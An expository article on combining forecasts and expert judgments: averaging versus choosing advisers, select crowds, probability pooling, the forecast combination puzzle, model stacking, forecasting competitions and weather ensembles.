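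A typical fox did better than a typical hedgehog but worse than a group of either. This qualifies Tetlock's remark that foxes can do in their heads what would otherwise take a whole group of hedgehogs. Someone who can consult only one expert should therefore prefer a fox. Someone who can average many experts loses little by including hedgehogs, as long as they don't all share the same theory.

Kokotajlo reports that Tetlock advises forecasters to build many causal models of a problem and combine the resulting judgments. That advice is based partly on interviews with superforecasters. The scenario exercise that made foxes less accurate in the 2005 study shows how this approach can go wrong. Collins reports that when the experts considered whether Canada would break up, their probabilities for separate scenarios added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes. Even after the foxes adjusted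 their numbers to total 100%, they were only as accurate as the hedgehogs.

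## Averaging advisers or choosing the best one

A decision-maker who can consult several experts can average their answers or follow the one with the best record. In January 2006 *The Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of roughly 50 economists over the previous six months. Mannes, Soll and Larrick report in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* that Sohn's forecasts for the first half of 2006 ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

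In the Good Judgment Project, people who forecast well one year tended to forecast well the next, so a good record is some evidence of future accuracy. Whether it justifies trusting one expert and ignoring the rest depends on how much the experts differ in skill and how often they make the same mistakes.

### The two-adviser rule

Suppose two advisers estimate the same quantity. Neither has a systematic bias, and their errors are independent. Set the better adviser's typical error (its standard deviation) at 1 and the other's at *k*. The error of their average is half the sum of their errors, so its expected squared error is

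(1 + k²) / 4.

The better adviser's expected squared error is 1, so the average beats the better adviser if *k*² is less than 3, or *k* is less than 1.73. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive the same limit in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. If the better adviser is typically off by 10, averaging in a second adviser helps if the second is typically off by less than about 17.

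If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the average's expected squared error is (1 + k² + 2rk) / 4, and the limit becomes

√(3 + r²) − r.

At a correlation of 0.5 the limit is 1.30, and at 0.8 it is 1.11. Two advisers who rely on the same reports must therefore be almost equally good for their average to beat the better one.

These limits assume that the decision-maker knows which adviser is better. If the chance of picking the right one is *p*, the expected squared error of choosing is p + (1 − p)k². The table gives the value of *k* above which choosing beats averaging:

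| Chance of picking the better adviser | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.73 | 1.30 |
| 90% | 2.08 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 3.32 | 1.65 |
| 70% | averaging always wins | averaging always wins |

Suppose one adviser's typical error is twice the other's. If their errors are independent, choosing one adviser beats averaging the two only if the decision-maker has at least a 92% chance of picking the better one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a 75% chance is enough. Large differences in skill are usually easier to notice, so in practice the chance of picking the better adviser tends to rise with the gap in skill.

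Someone who knows how accurate the advisers are can do better than averaging them equally or choosing the best one by using unequal weights. If their errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to expected squared error, so an adviser with a third of the other's squared error should get 75% of the weight. With two advisers, even a rough weight beats equal weighting if it is closer to the best weight than 50% is. If the best weight for the more accurate adviser is 80%, any weight above 50% is an improvement, but if it is 60%, the weight has to be between 50% and 70%.

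Bednarik and Schultze find that weighting still works despite moderate misjudgments when the skill gap is large, and that averaging is safer when the gap is small or hard to see. They also tried a mixed strategy of averaging unless one adviser seemed to have less than a third of the other's squared error, and choosing that adviser if so. Weighting usually did better, because choosing the wrong adviser leads to such large errors.

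Correlated errors reduce the weight the weaker adviser should get. Huang, Broomell and Golman give the formula for two advisers in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*. If one adviser's typical error is 1.5 times the other's and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weaker adviser should get about 14% of the weight. Giving that adviser 50% would be worse than giving them none.

### What people do with advice

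In four experiments published in 2009, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick studied how people use a second opinion. According to Bednarik and Schultze, people settled on one of the two estimates in close to half of the cases and averaged them in about a fifth. In the rest, they mostly leaned towards one estimate without fully adopting it. Mannes and colleagues report that in one of the studies, people kept their own estimate 36.1% of the time, switched to the adviser's 10.0% of the time, and moved roughly halfway 17.5% of the time.

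Earlier research reported that people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, which made them look more moderate. Always moving 30% of the way towards the estimate of an equally good, independent adviser removes 42% of the expected squared error, nearly as much as the 50% that averaging removes. But someone who keeps their own estimate 70% of the time and adopts the adviser's 30% of the time also moves 30% on average, and if they can't tell which estimate is better, they don't reduce their expected squared error.

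Soll and Larrick identified three factors that determine whether choosing or averaging is better:

- the chance of spotting the better judge
- the difference in accuracy between the judges
- how much their information overlaps

These correspond to *p*, *k* and *r* in the two-adviser rule, although Soll and Larrick measured absolute error, not squared error. Choosing one adviser works better than averaging when the difference in skill is large and obvious. Mannes and colleagues give the example of a diner who goes into cardiac arrest in a restaurant, where the other diners should ask for a doctor rather than take a poll. Averaging was the better strategy in most of the situations that Soll and Larrick analysed, and people who frequently averaged usually did better than people who frequently chose.

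An experiment by Mannes and colleagues suggests how much accuracy people lose by trying to pick the best adviser. They paid 80 students for accurate forecasts of a US interest rate over 24 periods, using the predictions of 11 real economists. The students saw how accurate each economist had been but not the new predictions. Half of the students could choose either one economist or the average of all 11, and they chose one economist 80% of the time. Their forecasts missed by 0.52 percentage points on average. Always choosing the average would have taken no effort and reduced this to 0.48, so trying to pick the best economist increased the error by a modest amount, about 8%.

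### Why people underrate averaging

In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), Larrick and Soll trace the problem to a false belief that an average is only as accurate as the average judge. Their experiments found this belief across a range of tasks, but it is true only if the judges always err on the same side. Suppose the truth is 100. If two judges say 110 and 120, their average is off by 15, which is the mean of their errors of 10 and 20. If they say 90 and 120, their individual errors are the same size, but their average is off by only 5. Larrick and Soll call this bracketing, because the two estimates fall on either side of the truth. If it happens even once in a series of questions, averaging beats the average judge over the whole series.

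Mannes and colleagues asked 96 adults about a committee of five people whose predictions of film attendance miss by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Of the 96, 67 said the committee's average prediction would miss by 30. The answer would be about 15 if the errors were independent, unbiased and followed bell curves. Following the best member, who misses by only 10, would still be right in this example if that member's advantage were certain to last. But people who expect the average to miss by 30 would choose the best member for a poor reason, and would make the same choice if that member were much less outstanding.

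People's confidence that they can spot experts adds to the problem. Mannes and colleagues cite studies in which people mistook self-assurance or talkativeness for expertise. Some people will also look like experts on any question once the answer is known. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, asked 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas. The crowd's answer typically ranked near the 65th percentile of individuals, so about a third of people beat it on a given question, but the crowd was more consistent across questions.

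People also dislike the disagreement that makes averaging useful. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes an experiment in which participants imagined owning a retail company and rated teams of four consultants. Participants who saw only the consultants' fields preferred a team with varied expertise, but those who saw only the predictions preferred teams that agreed, which tended to be the teams with four specialists in the same field.

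### Select crowds

Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) propose a compromise called a select crowd (a "small crowd" in their early draft). The decision-maker ranks the judges by past accuracy and takes a simple average of the top few, usually about five. This requires only a rough ability to tell better judges from worse ones, which people seem to have more often than the ability to identify the very best.

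A small group can capture most of the benefit of averaging because each additional judge helps less than the one before. Soll asks students how many dollars' worth of nickels fit into a 1.5-litre water bottle. According to the Fuqua School of Business, one student's guess misses by $45 on average, the average of two guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30. Going from one guess to averaging two helps as much as going from ten to 50.

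To see when a select crowd beats both alternatives, suppose there are 20 unbiased judges. Five have a typical error of 10 and the other 15 have a typical error of 20. The expected squared errors are:

| Whose estimates count | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five good judges | 100 | 100 |
| All five good judges | 20 | 44 |
| Five judges chosen at random | 65 | 138 |
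| All 20 judges | 16 | 103 |

The 15 weaker judges cancel enough error to be worth including if the errors are independent, but if the errors are correlated, they mostly add a larger version of a shared mistake, and the five good judges do far better alone. Selecting five judges works only if past accuracy identifies the good ones, because five chosen at random do worse than the whole crowd in both cases. A select crowd therefore works when judges differ in skill, their records show who is better, and their errors overlap enough that adding more judges cancels little more error.

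The early draft tested the idea on 40 sets of laboratory estimates and on economists' forecasts of six US indicators from 1969 to 2009. The table shows each strategy's average error as a share of the average judge's error. The figures for select crowds are averages over all crowd sizes from two to ten members.

| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all judges | 0.63 | 0.79 |
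| Best judge in the last round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best judge on the longer record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Select crowd, ranked on the last round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Select crowd, ranked on the longer record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Select crowds clearly beat the best judge in all four comparisons. Averaged over all sizes, their advantage over the whole crowd was statistically significant only for economists ranked on the last round. But with the longer record, select crowds of seven beat the whole crowd in the laboratory data, and select crowds of six did so in the economic data.

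The 2014 paper added simulations and extended the analysis to 90 data sets. It found that five knowledgeable judges gave very accurate answers in a wide range of settings. Olsson and Loveday (2015) write in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* that the 2014 paper's results were best with roughly five to 13 judges, and that the recommendation to take the top five is a rule of thumb.

Olsson and Loveday then tested select crowds on US and euro-zone forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment from 1999 to 2013. They made 30 comparisons, each with a different combination of region, variable, period and forecast horizon. When they ranked forecasters by accuracy over the previous four quarters, the select crowd had 16% less squared error than the whole crowd on average and was more accurate in 87% of the comparisons. When they ranked forecasters on all earlier quarters, the select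 crowd had no advantage on average. Old results may be of little use for predicting who will forecast well now, at least in economics. Their method also used past data to set the size of the select crowd, typically at only two or three people, which they think is too few.

The most successful of Olsson and Loveday's ten methods started with everyone and repeatedly dropped the person whose removal most reduced the group's past error. The remaining group averaged about ten people and had 26% less squared error than the whole crowd. This method can drop a good forecaster who duplicates others and keep a weaker one whose mistakes offset the rest of the group's. Because they tried all ten methods on the same data, part of this method's advantage may be luck.

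### How long a track record has to be

Choosing which judges to include is easier than deciding how much weight each should get. Olsson and Loveday selected people by how much they had contributed to the crowd's accuracy, removed the weakest, and tried two ways of weighting the rest. The selected group had 22% less squared error than the whole crowd with equal weights, but 22% more with weights based on each person's past contribution, because those weights worked very well in some comparisons and very badly in others.

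Huang and colleagues developed a test for whether there is enough data to trust unequal weights. It assumes that a simple average is better, then finds the most plausible true biases, variances and correlations that would make this so. If the observed record would be very unlikely even with those values, the test rejects the simple average.

In their illustration, one of two unbiased judges has twice the other's typical error, and the correlation between their errors is 0.2. At this correlation, the two-adviser rule limits equal averaging to error ratios below 1.54, so someone who knew these facts should not average the two equally. But after ten simulated forecasts from each judge, the test gave a p-value of 0.34, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so ten forecasts were not enough to establish even a twofold difference in skill.

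Larger simulations with five judges compared eight weighting methods with the simple average. The test worked best on four of them, including averaging the top three judges. With 32 past judgments per judge, it identified these four methods as better than the simple average in 53% of the cases where they were. This rose to 83% with 64 judgments and 99% with 128. The other four methods often gave the judges nearly equal weights, so using them instead of the simple average made less difference.

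Huang and colleagues also applied the test to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. About 32 past judgments per forecaster were enough to trust the mathematically best weights for inflation, and about 48 were usually enough for unemployment. An adviser whose forecasts are scored once a quarter would need eight to twelve years to build that record. The conditions were also favourable, because the analysis excluded the crisis years 2008 and 2009 and used only forecasters with fairly complete records.

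Choosing a select crowd from a single year's results can still be reasonable, as it was for Olsson and Loveday, because a method can help on average long before anyone can be confident that it will help in a particular case. But most advisers on unusual decisions do not have even a year of comparable scored forecasts, so a decision-maker who weights them unequally is relying on an impression of their expertise. Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate weights for statistical models.

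### Pooling probabilities

Common ways of averaging probabilities can lead to different decisions. The Abbottabad advisers' estimates of 95%, 80% and 40% have a mean of 72% and a median of 80%. A third method averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability. The advisers' odds are 19, 4 and 0.67 to 1, which combine to about 3.7 to 1, or 79%. A president who required at least 75% would approve the raid using the median or the log-odds average, but not using the mean.

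The methods also differ in how much influence they give to extreme forecasts. If two advisers say 50% and a third says 99.9%, the median is 50% and the mean is about 67%, but averaging log odds gives 91%. If the third adviser said 100%, that forecast alone would determine the log-odds average, because its odds would be infinite.

Pooled probabilities are often too close to 50%, for two reasons. Each forecaster may have evidence that the others lack, and therefore be less confident than someone who had all of it. Random errors also tend to pull the mean towards the middle, since a forecaster who should say 98% has much more room to err downwards than upwards. The Good Judgment Project's adjustment towards 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremizing or sharpening, is a way to correct for this. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

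sharpened odds = (pooled odds)ᵃ.

For the raid, *a* = 1.5 turns odds of 3.7 to 1 into about 7.1 to 1, which raises the probability from 79% to 88%. With *a* = 2, the probability rises to 93%.

The right power, *a*, depends on how much the advisers' evidence overlaps. For the two advisers who each moved from 50% to 80%, *a* should be 2 if their evidence was separate and 1 if it was the same. Setting *a* too high is as harmful as setting it too low, since reporting 93% when the right probability is 79% worsens the expected score on the one-outcome Brier scale by about 0.02, and so does reporting 79% when the right probability is 93%.

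Sharpening can also make forecasts less accurate if the forecasters are already overconfident, or if they have shared their evidence, as members of a team do. Anyone who chooses the power that would have worked on past questions may also be fitting it to chance results. That may be why one expert later thought the Good Judgment Project's success with this step looked like a fluke.

Sharpening can also move the forecast for an unlikely event in the wrong direction. Suppose everyone gives an event a 10% chance before investigating, and two advisers then find separate evidence that leads each of them to say 30%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by nearly four, so together they justify about 62%. But sharpening with *a* = 2 reduces the pooled forecast from 30% to about 16%, because it moves any probability below 50% towards zero. The correct adjustment moves the forecast away from the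 original 10%, and the advisers can make it only if they agree on that starting point.

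## Combining statistical models and economic forecasts

Statistical models can have longer records than most human advisers, because an economist can run a model on decades of old data and compare its forecasts with what happened. Those records make it easier to test whether calculated weights beat a simple average. In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for combining two forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, credits their paper with popularizing the combining of forecasts.

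### The Bates–Granger weights

Suppose two unbiased forecasts have typical errors of σ₁ and σ₂, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. The weight on the first forecast that gives the lowest expected squared error is

w = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

and the second forecast gets the rest.

For example, one model of a company's sales growth is typically off by 3 percentage points and another by 4, so their expected squared errors are 9 and 16. If the errors are independent, the better model should get 16/25, or 64%, of the weight. If the correlation is 0.5, it should get 10/13, or 77%. The table compares the best weights with two simpler choices, weights of 64% and 36% whatever the correlation, and equal weights:

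| Error correlation | Best weight on the better model | Squared error with the best weights | With 64% and 36% | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 8.3 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.9 | 153% | 8.0 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the better model gets a weight of 153% and the weaker one −53%. If the better model predicts growth of 2% and the weaker one 3%, the combined forecast is about 1.5%, lower than either. The two models usually miss in the same direction and the weaker one misses by more, so when the weaker model gives the higher figure, both are probably too high.

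But such weights are risky if the correlation is wrong. If a forecaster uses 153% and −53% when the true correlation is 0.5, the expected squared error is 15.8, compared with 9.3 for equal weights. Bates and Granger therefore also suggested ignoring the correlation and weighting each forecast in inverse proportion to its past squared error, which gives the 64% and 36% in the example. Wang and colleagues report that in larger studies in 1974 and 1983, combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that tried to account for them.

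### The forecast combination puzzle

If forecasters knew the true errors and correlations, the best weights could never do worse than equal weights, but in practice equal weights often do better than weights estimated from past data. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarizes their finding that the best weighting schemes were often those that made little or no use of past data.

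In a forecasting competition with results published in 1982, a simple average beat the individual methods across 1,001 series. A 2013 study of growth and unemployment forecasts found few schemes that beat the simple average. In a 2021 comparison, the best method varied by data source, but simple averages improved accuracy more on average than complex methods did. However, Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tried five ways of estimating weights in *The Combination of Forecasts*, and two of them beat the simple average.

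The same literature offers some support for limiting the influence of extreme forecasts. Wang and colleagues find no consensus on whether the mean or the median is more accurate. But they cite a 2008 study in which two adjusted means looked attractive, particularly when the forecasts differed a lot. One drops the most extreme forecasts, and the other replaces them with the nearest remaining value.

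### Why estimated weights disappoint

In 2009 Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis explained the puzzle by the cost of estimating weights. Forecasters have to infer errors and correlations from a limited record, so the weights contain errors of their own. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, put this into a formula. If the estimated weight varies independently of the two forecasts, the expected squared error of the combination is

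(error at the average weight) + (variance of the weight) × (variance of the gap between the forecasts).

In the sales example with a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the gap is 9 + 16 − 12 = 13. Equal weights have an expected squared error about 0.94 above the minimum. An estimated weight that is right on average beats equal weights if its variance times 13 is below 0.94, so its standard deviation must be less than 27 percentage points. This limit equals the distance between the best weight, 77%, and the equal weight, 50%. The same limit applies to a rough weight for two advisers.

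Forecasters usually estimate the weights from the same data as the forecasts. In that case, the combination can be biased even if both forecasts are unbiased.

Claeskens and colleagues measured the cost in a simulation that they repeated a million times for each setting. They used 30 past values of an artificial series to estimate the weights, then combined two forecasts of the next value, one based on the latest value and one on the value before it. The table gives the expected squared errors for three of their settings, with a column for the better forecast alone that follows from the same settings:

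| Weaker forecast's squared error, relative to the better one's | Better forecast alone | Equal weights | Estimated weights, ignoring correlation | Estimated weights, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 times | 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 1.6 times | 1.69 | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 2.3 times | 2.32 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

When the two forecasts are equally good, the full formula does 3 to 4% worse than equal weights, and a version that ignores the correlation does almost no worse. When one forecast is much better, the full formula beats equal weights by about 16%, but using only the better forecast does nearly as well as the formula. Estimated weights are useful because they do reasonably well in all three settings, and a forecaster often doesn't know which one applies.

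The added error of 3 to 4% fits a rough rule from regression analysis that each weight estimated from *n* past forecasts raises the expected squared error by about 1/*n*. Combining two forecasts requires estimating only one weight, because the weights sum to one. Combining ten requires estimating nine, so with 40 quarters of data the extra error is more than a fifth. Estimated weights are unlikely to reduce the error by that much if the ten forecasts are about equally good.

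Changing conditions make the problem worse, because weights based on the past may not suit the future. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists such changes as a further cause, along with forecasts that are all so weak that the best weights are close to equal. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a model that had seemed to add nothing to a better one did best after a sudden shift, while the earlier leader failed badly. A forecaster who had dropped the weaker model would have been without it after the shift.

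*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes the emphasis on estimation error. With enough data, estimating the weights adds almost no variability beyond that from estimating the models themselves, and standard tests can't distinguish estimated weights from equal ones. The two explanations are compatible, since an added error of 1/*n* disappears as the record grows. Smith and Wallis also judged that the advantage of equal weights in one of Stock and Watson's examples had "no practical significance". So the puzzle is mostly that estimated weights fail to help, and only sometimes that they do serious harm.

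Calculated weights are most likely to beat equal ones when there are few forecasts to combine, a long and stable record, and clear differences in skill. One method from 2019 compromises between the two by dropping some forecasts and pulling the weights on the others towards equality. Forecasters can also learn the weights from thousands of similar series at once, which provides far more data than any single series.

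### Bayesian model averaging and stacking

In Bayesian model averaging, a statistician weights each model by the probability that it is true, instead of by its past errors. Each model starts with a prior probability, which the statistician multiplies by the probability of the observed data under that model. The products, rescaled to add up to 100%, are the weights. If one of the models is true and the priors are right, no other method does better on average.

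*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which every model is wrong. The data come from a bell curve centred on 3.4, with a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidate models are bell curves of the same width, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so the models centred on 3 and 4 are the closest to the truth.

If all eight models start out equally likely and the observations average exactly 3.4, the odds in favour of the model at 3 over the model at 4 are e^(0.1n) to 1, where *n* is the number of observations:

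| Observations | Weight on the model at 3 | Weight on the model at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 27% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

Each observation slightly favors 3 over 4 on average, and these small advantages multiply. With 100 observations, the method predicts almost exactly 3, and more data will never move it to 3.4.

In stacking, the statistician leaves out one observation, fits every model to the rest, and records how well each predicts the missing observation. After repeating this for every observation, the statistician chooses the weights that would have given the best combined predictions. In the example, the weights approach roughly 60% on the model at 3 and 40% on the model at 4, which centres the mixture on about 3.4.

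The mixture still differs from the true model because it is slightly too wide, with a standard deviation of about 1.11. But if each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, the mixture beats every member on average. It scores only about 0.01 below the true model, compared with 0.08 below for the model at 3.

Bayesian model averaging weights each candidate by the probability that it produced the data, whereas stacking chooses the weights so that the mixture will best predict new data. A stacking weight of 40% on the model at 4 therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 40% chance of being true. Here, everyone could know that it is false and still want to include it.

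Duplicate models also affect Bayesian averaging more than stacking. With 15 observations, the odds for the model at 3 over the model at 4 are about 4.5 to 1. Adding four more copies of the model at 4, each with the same prior, gives the five copies together more weight than the model at 3. When Yao and colleagues added such copies, Bayesian averaging became less accurate while stacking hardly changed. Giving near-duplicates lower priors can correct this, but someone has to notice the overlap first, as with overlapping arguments.

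Bayesian weights are also sensitive to prior assumptions that barely affect predictions. Making a vague prior on one parameter ten times wider reduces the model's weight by a factor of about ten. In a simulation where the largest of 15 regression models was true, stacking put all the weight on that model once there was enough data, but Bayesian averaging with the chosen priors did not.

Like other estimated weights, stacking weights are unstable when data are scarce. Stacking also needs outcomes, so it can't supply weights for perspectives that nobody has scored. Yao and colleagues would prefer to build one larger model that includes all the candidates as special cases, but they recommend stacking because such a model is often too difficult to build.

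### The M4 and M5 competitions

Forecasting competitions test methods on data that the entrants haven't seen. The best known are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis started. The first used 1,001 time series, and its results appeared in 1982.

The fourth, M4, used 100,000 series from several fields. According to its organizers' summary, *The M4 Competition* (2018), 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical models. The organizers' benchmark was a simple average of three standard methods, and none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat it. The winner, a hybrid of a neural network and a statistical method, had close to 10% less error than the benchmark. The second-place method was a combination weighted by a machine-learning algorithm that had learned from the whole collection which models suited which kinds of series.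 Simple combinations remained competitive with this approach, and a median of four simple statistical models came sixth.

M5, held in 2020, asked for 28 days of forecasts of Walmart's daily sales, for individual products and for larger groups. In *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), the organizers report that only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat the best of their 24 benchmarks. The top five did so by more than 20%:

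| Place | How the team forecast each product's sales | Improvement on the best benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal average of 6 models | 22.4% |
| 2 | Equal average of 5 models | 21.3% |
| 3 | Equal average of 43 neural networks | 20.2% |
| 4 | One model for each store and week | 20.1% |
| 5 | One model for each department, then rescaled | 20.1% |

The top three all used equal weights, which is good evidence that a simple average can win a large competition. But the fourth and fifth teams did almost as well without averaging separate models. Most of the improvement on the benchmark therefore probably came from what all five had in common, which was machine learning across thousands of related series, with information such as prices and holidays. (The models in fourth and fifth place were themselves built from many decision trees, so the contrast with combining is not complete.)

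The top 50 teams averaged about 40% less error than the benchmark on total sales, but only about 3% less on individual products.

M5 also shows how hard it is to pick the best forecast in advance. Teams could make many submissions but had to select one for the final ranking. If every team had selected its most accurate submission, 672 would have beaten the best benchmark instead of 415. Part of that difference is luck, since choosing the best of several submissions afterwards favors the lucky ones. The winner averaged the forecasts of two kinds of model instead of relying on the kind that was more accurate on average in earlier tests, because that kind was also less stable.

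### Pretrained models

Since M5, researchers have built large models pretrained on huge collections of time series that can forecast a new series without further training. These models could make combining less useful, because a single one has already learned from more data than most forecasters could collect.

Combinations of models still performed best in 2025. *TimeCopilot* (2025) reports that an ensemble of three pretrained models, Chronos-2, TimesFM and TiRex, had the best overall result on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with more than 144,000 series. The computation cost about $24. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared 33 ways of combining models on about 90,000 series and found that combinations outperformed individual models. *Synapse* (2025), which proposes weights that adapt to the data, uses the plain median of several pretrained models as a strong baseline.

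A simple average can fail when the models it combines vary widely in quality. *REATS* (August 2026) uses a language model to decide how to combine forecasts. No single pretrained model was best on every data set, which favours combining. But in a second test, with smaller models of very uneven quality, one model had a mean squared error of 1.67. The simple average scored 0.317, worse than the best single model, while the language model's combination scored 0.108.

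The best recent evidence for a single model comes from *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which tested Google's TimesFM-3 and other methods in 36 simulated scenarios. TimesFM-3 beat an average of classical methods, similar to the M4 benchmark, in all 29 comparisons where the difference was statistically significant. The average did badly when the seasonal pattern changed over time. The Theta method, another classical technique, failed there too, because it assumes a fixed pattern.

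Other pretrained models were less dependable. Chronos-2 and AutoARIMA, an automated classical method, each won ten significant comparisons against the other, and TiRex lost to AutoARIMA by 12 to 9. Even TimesFM-2.5, from the same family as TimesFM-3, had more than twice the error of the best method in its worst scenario. A forecaster would therefore have needed to know which pretrained model to trust. TimesFM-3 beat an average of older methods, but it might not beat an average that included its own forecasts.

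## Weather and climate ensembles

Weather forecasters usually find out within days whether they were right, so they can test ways of combining forecasts more thoroughly than almost anyone else. They build ensembles in two ways, by running one model many times from slightly different starting states and by pooling the forecasts of several models.

Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere exactly, and small differences today can lead to very different weather several days ahead, as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) explains in *TIGGE at 20* (2026). Running a model from 50 plausible starting states shows how much this uncertainty affects the forecast. If 35 of the 50 runs produce rain on Saturday, the ensemble gives a 70% chance of rain. But all the runs use the same equations, so a model that makes nights too warm will do so in every run.

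Pooling different models can cancel some of these errors because each simplifies the atmosphere differently. Researchers have been able to test pooled forecasts since October 2006 using TIGGE, an archive of ensemble forecasts from 13 weather centres.

### Does the spread match the error?

When the runs of an ensemble barely differ, the forecast looks certain. To check whether that certainty is justified, forecasters use the spread-skill ratio. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, define it as

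√(average variance of the runs / average squared error of their mean).

If the real weather behaves like one more run of the ensemble, it should typically be about as far from the mean as the runs are, so the ratio of spread to error should be close to 1. If the runs typically differ from their mean by 1.5 degrees but the mean is typically off by 2 degrees, the ratio is 0.75 and the ensemble is overconfident, as raw ensembles from physics-based models usually are.

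The ratio is an average, so an ensemble with the same spread every day could score 1 even though its spread doesn't show which days are more predictable. Forecasters therefore also check the ensemble's calibration.

### Why a pool can beat its best model

In *The rationale behind the success of multi-model ensembles in seasonal forecasting* (2005), Hagedorn, Doblas-Reyes and Palmer found that pooling worked mainly because the individual models were overconfident. They used seven models of the ocean and atmosphere from European centres to make retrospective forecasts of seasons from 1980 to 2001. Each model was run nine times per forecast, and the pool combined all 63 runs with equal weights.

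The table shows how well the ensembles predicted whether summer temperatures in the tropics would be above average. A skill of 0.2 means a Brier score 20% lower than the score from always forecasting the event's long-run frequency. Skill is the sum of the calibration and discrimination components, minus 1.

| Ensemble | Years | Calibration | Discrimination | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single model, 9 runs | 1980–2001 | 0.838 | 0.099 | −0.064 |
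| Best single model, 9 runs | 1980–2001 | 0.926 | 0.169 | 0.095 |
| Seven models pooled, 63 runs | 1980–2001 | 0.990 | 0.213 | 0.204 |
| ECMWF's model alone, 54 runs | 1987–1999 | 0.959 | 0.211 | 0.170 |
| Models pooled, 54 runs | 1987–1999 | 0.994 | 0.227 | 0.222 |

The pool had more than twice the skill of the best single model, and about 60% of the difference came from better calibration. All seven models were overconfident. Part of the pool's advantage came from having 63 runs instead of nine, so Hagedorn and colleagues also ran ECMWF's model 54 times and compared those runs with 54 drawn from the pool. The pool still had more skill, and about two thirds of its remaining advantage came from calibration.

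In one forecast for the summer of 1987, two models gave a 100% chance that the sea at a point in the tropical Pacific would be more than 1 degree warmer than usual. Five models gave this no chance, and the pool gave it about 30%. The sea was that warm, so on the one-outcome Brier scale the pool scores 0.49, compared with 0 for the two models that were right and 1 for the five that were wrong. Anyone who knew which two models to trust should have ignored the pool, but different models did best in the same kind of forecast for 1988.

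The best model also changed with the season and with how far ahead the forecast was made. Across eight such combinations for Pacific sea temperatures, six of the seven models came first at least once, and one model was best in two combinations and worst in another. The pool's correlation with the actual temperatures was at most 8% higher than that of whichever model was best. But someone who always relied on the model that came first most often would have done 30% worse than the pool in one combination.

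Pooling didn't always help. In the winter of 1997–98, the models had similar errors over the tropical Atlantic, and combining them removed little of the error. In rainfall forecasts, two weak models together could do worse than an equally large ensemble from one good model, although any three models together beat any one model alone. Hagedorn and colleagues accept that a pool would lose to a model that was better than the rest in every respect, but they treat that case as hypothetical.

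### AI weather ensembles

AI has made that case less hypothetical. An AI weather model learns from decades of reconstructed past weather instead of solving physical equations. Developers train the leading AI ensembles to minimize the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the squared error of the forecast probabilities over every possible threshold, such as "below 10 degrees" and "below 11 degrees". The score penalizes runs that are too close together or too far apart.

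Google DeepMind's latest system produces 64 forecasts, each 15 days long, by injecting random noise into its network. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compares the system with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, long the standard for such forecasts. At weather stations not in its training data, the system's short-range temperature error was up to 40% lower. Part of this gain came from training on other stations, and weather services usually correct physics-based forecasts for local errors before using them, which would narrow the gap. For measurements higher in the atmosphere, the system improved on its predecessor by about 5%, equivalent to six extra hours of warning, a gain that traditionally took physics-based forecasting about two and a half years.

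ECMWF has run an AI ensemble, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one since July 2025. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, report that AIFS is ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy, but that the raw physics-based forecasts were substantially better at every range examined. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues also found that the physics-based ensemble predicted temperatures at British weather stations better in the winter of 2024–25. ECMWF upgraded AIFS in May 2026. Over six weeks that summer, WeatherNext 3 had about 10% less error than the upgraded AIFS in the first week of each forecast, measured against upper-atmosphere observations.

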